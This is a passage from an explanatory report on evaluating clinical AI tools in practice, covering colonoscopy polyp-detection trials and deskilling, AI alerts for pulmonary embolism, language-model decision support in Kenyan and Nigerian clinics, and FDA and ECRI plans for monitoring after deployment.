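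Skilled endoscopists may have less to gain from AI software. Two studies tested this by measuring the same doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. *A Nationwide study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection* (2025) gives interim results from NAIAD, a British trial, for 34 endoscopists at eight hospitals. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The Norwegian figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

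| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIAD, non-experts | 19.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| NAIAD, experts | 40.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In both studies, only the less experienced group improved significantly with software. But the VA study, with 816 endoscopists, found similar gains at every level of earlier performance, even among those who had been finding adenomas in over 65% of patients. The gains did not vary with years of experience either. NICE's reviewers also found mixed evidence on experience. The results may conflict partly because experience is a poor measure of skill. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps more often than their experienced colleagues in every phase, though they may also have overestimated polyp sizes.

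Changes in who is examined, and by whom, can create or hide a gain of a few percentage points. In the Norwegian study, the inexperienced group's rate seems to have stayed 4.4 points above its starting level after the software was removed. However, the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did 56 of the group's 476 examinations in that last phase, compared with 299 of 678 in the first. If every doctor had kept their initial rate, this change alone would have raised the group's rate to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change (odds ratio 1.03) using a statistical model that accounts for differences between doctors.

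Doctors may also try harder during a trial, but this exaggerates the software's benefit only if they make more effort with it than without it. Without blinding, researchers can't rule this out, and no study here measured effort directly. The VA researchers found no significant difference in withdrawal time, but it was recorded in only a minority of examinations.

### Detection without AI after doctors get used to it

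A trial would also exaggerate the software's benefit if doctors who use it regularly become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had joined a randomised trial in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

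| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in colonoscopies performed without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall occurred at all four centres, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who come to rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an earlier experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using polyp detection software.

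The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, detection would have fallen even with no change in how the doctors worked. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this thoroughly because they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. They also had no withdrawal times, which could have shown whether the endoscopists were hurrying.

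The detection rate with AI on is hard to interpret for the same reason. It was 3 points lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced, although an earlier trial of the same product had found a relative gain of about 20%. Detection would fall on days with and without AI if the patients had changed, or if doctors had become less careful in their searches overall.

Detection rates tended to fall most for the centres and doctors that started with the highest rates, which could partly reflect luck in the first period. Such luck can explain differences between centres better than it can explain a fall at all four. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, so any loss in detection probably involved mainly less dangerous lesions.

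Later studies haven't reproduced the fall seen in Poland, but none has repeated the design. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found that experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times their original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether when their performance was measured, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors might search less carefully while they regularly use AI and recover once they stop. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, where much of any loss could occur.

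NAIAD's interim results are even less conclusive. The experts' detection rate fell from 40.0% to 31.1% after the AI was removed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the trial averaged only about 14 patients per doctor in each phase. Its researchers say overall detection returned to baseline. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived, but they followed doctors for three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

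*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A temporary loss of attention is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish lasting loss of skill. Researchers would need data from similar centres without AI over the same months to separate the effect of AI from a change in patients.

### A control arm that already knows the tool

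The choice of control can also reverse the result in the Polish data. A trial run entirely after AI arrived would compare detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, suggesting a gain of 2.9 percentage points. Compared with the same doctors' rate before AI, detection with the software was 3.1 points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but Budzyń and colleagues argue that comparisons like the first could have inflated the gains in published trials. A control arm is meant to represent ordinary care, which doctors who regularly use AI may no longer provide when they work without it.

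Both comparisons can be useful. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how its doctors perform before they have used it. A hospital that has had the software for years may need to know what will happen if it breaks down, and doctors who are used to the software are the right control for that. It would be a mistake to use this second comparison to justify buying the software.

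Researchers can guard against a weakened control arm by recording detection before the software arrives and by including clinics that never receive it. The VA study did both. Detection rose from its earlier level at the facilities with AI and hardly changed at those without it, so a weakened control arm can't explain the gain. It could still explain part of the difference between the VA's 4.9 points and the 8 points in the pooled trials, but only if the doctors in those trials had used the software enough to change how they worked without it.

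### How guideline panels weighed the evidence

No trial has yet measured whether the software prevents bowel cancer, so guideline panels relied on a simulation of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. The results below, from the ESGE statement, are per 10,000 patients over ten years.

| Outcome | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
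| Extra patients needing surveillance colonoscopies | – | 635 |

For each cancer prevented, about 58 more people would need surveillance. The estimate of cancers prevented assumes that adenomas found with software matter as much as those found through better technique, which NICE's experts doubted. One expert estimated that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer.

Three panels used this evidence and reached different conclusions:

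- Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, the BMJ guideline, made a weak recommendation against routine use.
- The American Gastroenterological Association, in AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, made no recommendation either way.
- The ESGE panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour, limited to screening and surveillance.

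The panels differed over how much weight to give a small, uncertain benefit against a much more likely burden. They can't have differed much over the facts. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the AGA and BMJ panels shared an evidence review, and Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA panel, is also an author of the BMJ guideline. The BMJ panel thought most well-informed patients would not accept extra colonoscopies and anxiety for so small a benefit, while the ESGE majority thought most would accept them for a chance of avoiding cancer. Both had to guess, because neither had studies that asked patients about this particular choice.

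The AGA panel gave adenoma detection some weight as an indirect sign of benefit. But it made no recommendation because it judged the long-term evidence too uncertain and the benefits and harms too closely balanced (Healio, *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit*, 2025). The association planned to update its guideline within one to two years.

Health services have since had to decide whether to use the devices without knowing their effect on cancer. The VA bought them for all its facilities based on its detection results and user survey. In March 2026, NICE allowed the English health service to use six products for four years while the companies gather more evidence. The companies must report detection by type and size of polyp, changes in patients' treatment and follow-up, and cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy. In NICE's economic model,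 each product had a roughly even chance of being worth its cost.

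## Usage records and monitoring after deployment

A hospital that uses an AI tool can study it without a trial, because its software already records much of what happens. Most of these records cover outcomes, such as how many cancers a clinic found or how often doctors agreed with the tool. To find out how the tool affected a decision, the hospital also needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the tool's output.

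### What a hospital needs to record

The table lists five items to record for each case and the terms of the miss-rate formula that depend on them. As before, *s* is the share of disease that the tool marks, *a* and *b* are the reader's miss rates on marked and unmarked disease without the tool, and *a′* and *b′* are the same rates with it.

| Item | Terms that need it | What the hospital can't tell without it |
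|---|---|---|
| Clinician's opinion before the output | *a*, *b* | Whether the output changed the decision |
| The output itself | All five | Which misses were on marked disease |
| When the clinician opened the output | None directly | Whether the first opinion was really unaided |
| Final decision | *a′*, *b′* | How well clinician and tool did together |
| Later truth, such as a biopsy or follow-up | All five | Whether a change of mind was right |

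Suppose software flags 100 patients who have a blood clot, and the radiologists' final reports mention 90 of the clots. If the radiologists had noted 88 before they opened the output, the software added two. If they had noted only 60, it added 30. Without a record of those first opinions, the hospital couldn't tell which had happened. It also couldn't tell whether a radiologist who left an unmarked clot out of the report never saw it, or dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

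Recording a first opinion need not take much time. At five seconds per click, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour would spend about four extra minutes per hour. The software could stay hidden until the click, which would also enforce second-reader use. However, undercalling could make this baseline look worse than ordinary unaided reading, as in a sequential reader study. In concurrent use there is no unaided opinion to record, so the hospital must measure *a* and *b* some other way.

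Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each visit, they recorded a community health worker's first care plan and the version the worker revised after feedback from a large language model (LLM). A physician separately examined and treated the same patient. In 491 of the visits, the physician also rated the two plans without knowing which one came after the feedback.

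The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and their diagnoses in 41%, and most found the feedback helpful, but the physicians saw little or no improvement. The model averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

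The paired plans show that the health workers weren't filtering out the less helpful advice. If the clinics had kept only the final plans and the satisfaction survey, the tool would have looked successful. However, the health workers knew that they would get feedback and that somebody else would treat the patient, so they may have taken less care over both plans than they would in ordinary work.

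### Five years of AI for blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used a much larger set of records from routine work, but the records did not include first opinions. They covered 117,063 CT scans ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The scans came from eight sites of one academic health system between 2012 and 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022.

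When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and displayed an orange alert with a preview of the key image. The records include the software's result, whether the radiologist moved the cursor over the preview, when the radiologist opened the scan and signed the report, and the diagnosis in the report. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. Many radiologists therefore probably formed some view before the alert, but nobody recorded it.

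Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the software flagged, and agreed that there was no clot in 97% of the others. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year but only 12% by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. The share of unflagged scans in which they diagnosed a clot stayed at 2–3%.

### Learning or deference

The fall in rejected flags could mean that radiologists learned how good the software was, or that they stopped checking it. Both can produce the same record, as the invented figures below show. Of 100 flags, 88 are on real clots and 12 are false.

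| | Real clots rejected (of 88) | False flags rejected (of 12) | All flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second year, after learning | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Second year, after growing deference | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Radiologists who had learned would accept more correct flags and still reject most false ones, while those who deferred would accept more of both. With deference, six more patients would receive a diagnosis, and probably blood thinners, for a clot they didn't have. Some patients in this example would still benefit, because radiologists would reject fewer flags for real clots than in the first year.

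Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the software arrived and 10.3% afterwards, so the records show no sign that they began accepting large numbers of false flags. But the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and this change in patients could hide a change in how radiologists read. The mix of sites and radiologists also changed, which could have altered the rejection rate even if no radiologist behaved differently.

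Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the software's flag on the first scan, both the radiologist and the software detected a clot on the second in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. These percentages imply only about 26 patients, and some of the clots may have formed between the scans. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, neither detected one on the second scan in 54% of cases. Treatment may have dissolved those clots, so the second scans don't show that the first diagnoses were wrong.

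Use of the preview doesn't settle the question either. Radiologists who looked at a moderate share of the previews agreed with 91% of flags, compared with 81% for both those who looked at the fewest and those who looked at the most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who looked at the fewest bypassed the alerts, while those who looked at the most checked them closely. If so, the same agreement rate can come from opposite habits.

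A hospital could better tell whether radiologists were learning or deferring to the software by asking experts to reread a random sample of flagged scans, including those where radiologists had accepted the flag, without seeing the software's output or the original report. It could then compare the share of false flags that radiologists accepted each year. Checking whether radiologists had also begun to trust the software when it flagged nothing would require a sample of unflagged scans. That sample would have to be much larger, because few unflagged scans contain a clot.

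The study also reports that the average radiologist's volume nearly doubled, from 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the software may have made the work more efficient, but they also mention changes in staffing and in the number of scans ordered. Those changes could account for much of the rise. The total number of scans was only 16% higher in the AI period, but that period was shorter (about five years at the largest sites, compared with more than seven before), so scans per month rose by roughly 70%, from about 600 to over 1,000. Even ten such scans a month are a small part of most radiologists' work, so the increase is weak evidence about their overall productivity.

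The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis barely changed, going from 3.6 to 3.7 hours. Most of that time is probably spent waiting, so we can't tell from this average whether radiologists read scans faster. Patient mortality was also roughly unchanged. The software and the radiologists disagreed on only about 3% of scans, so even a considerable change in how well radiologists resolved those cases might not noticeably change the mortality rate.

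### A background safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language-model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool used GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, which funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

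In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The newer version runs in the background as a second reader. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medication, the model reviews it. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red alert opens a window that they must acknowledge before continuing. They can then change the decision or leave it.

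Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Penda also had to adjust the threshold for red alerts, because the model at first raised too many about missing details in patients' histories.

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, the model reviewed the records, but nobody saw the alerts. Penda could then compare how often visits ended with an unresolved red alert between the two groups, which it called the "left in red" rate.

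At first, the two groups had similar rates, so clinicians were often not seeing or not acting on the alerts. Penda then began more active training. Colleagues at each clinic coached the clinicians, and managers told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The table shows results before and after this change, with 95% confidence intervals for the error reductions.

| Measure | First month | After active training began |
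|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with alerts | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, silent mode | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Training may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed a fault that had been delaying the alerts. The reductions are relative. Based on the published figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49% of visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

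The records also give better evidence of learning than the pulmonary embolism study does, because the model first reviews each step before the clinician has seen an alert about it. The share of visits with a red alert at a first review fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool were apparently avoiding some problems before any alert. They may have been giving better care or have learned what to write to avoid a red alert.

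The "left in red" rate has a similar weakness as a target because it measures agreement with the tool. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis stayed red, compared with 21% where it was green. Red alerts were therefore informative, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red had no such error. A clinician with a low rate might be careful or might be accepting wrong advice to improve their ranking.

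The physicians counted errors from written notes alone, so an alert that makes a clinician write fuller notes could lower the count without changing the care. The Nigerian study gives some reason to worry about this. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans written with AI feedback, while physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference.

Effects on patients are less clear. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't significant, and only about 38% of patients answered.

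### The later randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested how almost the same tool affected patients' outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled patients from April to July 2025. The results came out in June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

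Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the effect, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of the tool (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). There is good reason to adjust, because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

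Expert reviewers again gave higher ratings to notes by clinicians who had the tool. A panel also checked 1,000 red alerts, judging the alert and the clinician's response separately. It rated 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. As in the radiology studies, many correct prompts had less effect than they could have had.

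Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts. It also began four days after that study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control arm may already have learned from the tool. Both would make a real benefit harder to detect. The trial's measure, treatment failure within two weeks, would also miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. If she had sent the child home, that might not have counted as a treatment failure.

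### Ways to test a tool in a running service

A service can choose among four designs that supply what ordinary records lack.

| Design | What it measures well | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent operation | *s*, *a*, *b* and false prompts | Delays any benefit | Software may flag disease that nobody acts on |
| Staggered introduction by site | Net effect of installing the tool | Needs many sites and a fixed timetable | Later sites wait for a tool that may help |
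| Random withholding of output | Effect of the output on the same clinicians | Needs many diseased cases | Some patients go without a check that may help |
| Planted test cases | *a′* and *b′* on chosen cases | Preparation and reading time | Deceives staff and takes time from patients |

In silent operation, the software analyses real cases but clinicians don't see its output, so their decisions provide an unaided baseline. The hospital also learns how the software performs on its own patients and equipment. The results show the largest possible gain from the software, but not the actual gain when clinicians use it. A silent period can also miss practical faults, such as the slow alerts that Penda discovered only by watching clinicians use the live tool. If the software detects something dangerous, the hospital could arrange for a second person to review the case after the clinician has decided,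 as GEMINI did in Scotland. The first decision would remain a fair baseline, but the patient's outcome would no longer show what happens without the software.

With staggered introduction, sites that are still waiting serve as controls for those that have started. This separates the tool's effect from changes that affect every site, if the order is random and the dates are far enough apart. In the pulmonary embolism study, the three largest sites, which supplied 75% of the scans, all started in August or September 2019. Most of the data therefore come close to a simple before-and-after comparison, and the pandemic began a few months after the tool was introduced. Making some sites wait is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps, or when a health service can't supply every site at once.

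Withholding the software from a random sample of cases comes closest to a continuous trial. The FDA suggested this for reader studies, and a hospital could do it for, say, one case in ten. A hospital group that does 12,000 scans a year for suspected pulmonary embolism would then have about 120 patients with clots in the withheld group. That would usually be enough to detect a difference between a 20% miss rate without the software and a 10% miss rate with it, but not a difference of a few points. A breast clinic with 12,000 mammograms would have about six cancers in the withheld group, far too few for a useful comparison.

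The display must make clear that the output is missing, although in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues even an explicit message didn't stop clinicians from treating a missing output as an all-clear. To protect patients, the hospital could release the output after the clinician signs the report, while the report can still be corrected. But clinicians who expect this later check could again undercall, which would make the tool look better than it is.

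A hospital knows the correct answer for each planted case and can choose cases that the software misses. In 12,000 mammograms, software that marks 90% of cancers would leave only about six unmarked. A clinic that planted 20 unmarked cancers could estimate *b′* within months. Evans and colleagues showed that radiologists may not notice that a mammogram was planted, but also that planting too many changes how common cancer is in the list. The hospital would need to keep the false reports out of real patients' records, and staff should agree to the general practice in advance. The method doesn't suit colonoscopy, which needs a live patient.

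### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure AI devices in routine use. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) says that many evaluations rely mainly on retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The emphasis has changed since 2020, when the agency saw no sign that mammography CAD needed studies after it went on sale.

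The request has six groups of questions, covering performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, triggers for closer review, human-AI interaction, and barriers and incentives. The two questions on interaction ask:

- how patterns of use and users' interactions with a device affect its performance over time;
- which design features, training and communication keep its use safe and effective as systems change.

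Answers to the first of these questions could provide evidence on learning and deference. The FDA did not specifically ask whether hospitals record the clinician's opinion before the clinician sees the output, although it did ask about data sources such as device logs and health records. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request set no new rules, and the FDA described it as a basis for discussion only.

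The FDA raised monitoring again in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. The FDA also asked how to divide responsibility for monitoring between manufacturers, hospitals and others.

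Repeating a benchmark would detect a decline in the software, but not a change in how people use it. If *s* stays the same while radiologists search less carefully and *b′* rises, the benchmark score won't change. The bargain would protect patients only if the monitoring also covered clinicians' decisions. Comments on the paper closed in October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with widely differing advice. Neither document requires anyone to keep the records described above.

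ECRI (2026), a patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network in August to cover errors by clinical AI, noting that the US had no central system for counting them. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. The sample is small and may not be typical, but the number of unsure answers suggests that many hospitals lack the records to check.

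On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating US hospitals, publish the results on public dashboards and test some devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The dashboards could show whether clinicians' agreement with a device changes over time, but ECRI would also need first opinions or independent rereadings from the hospitals to interpret a change.
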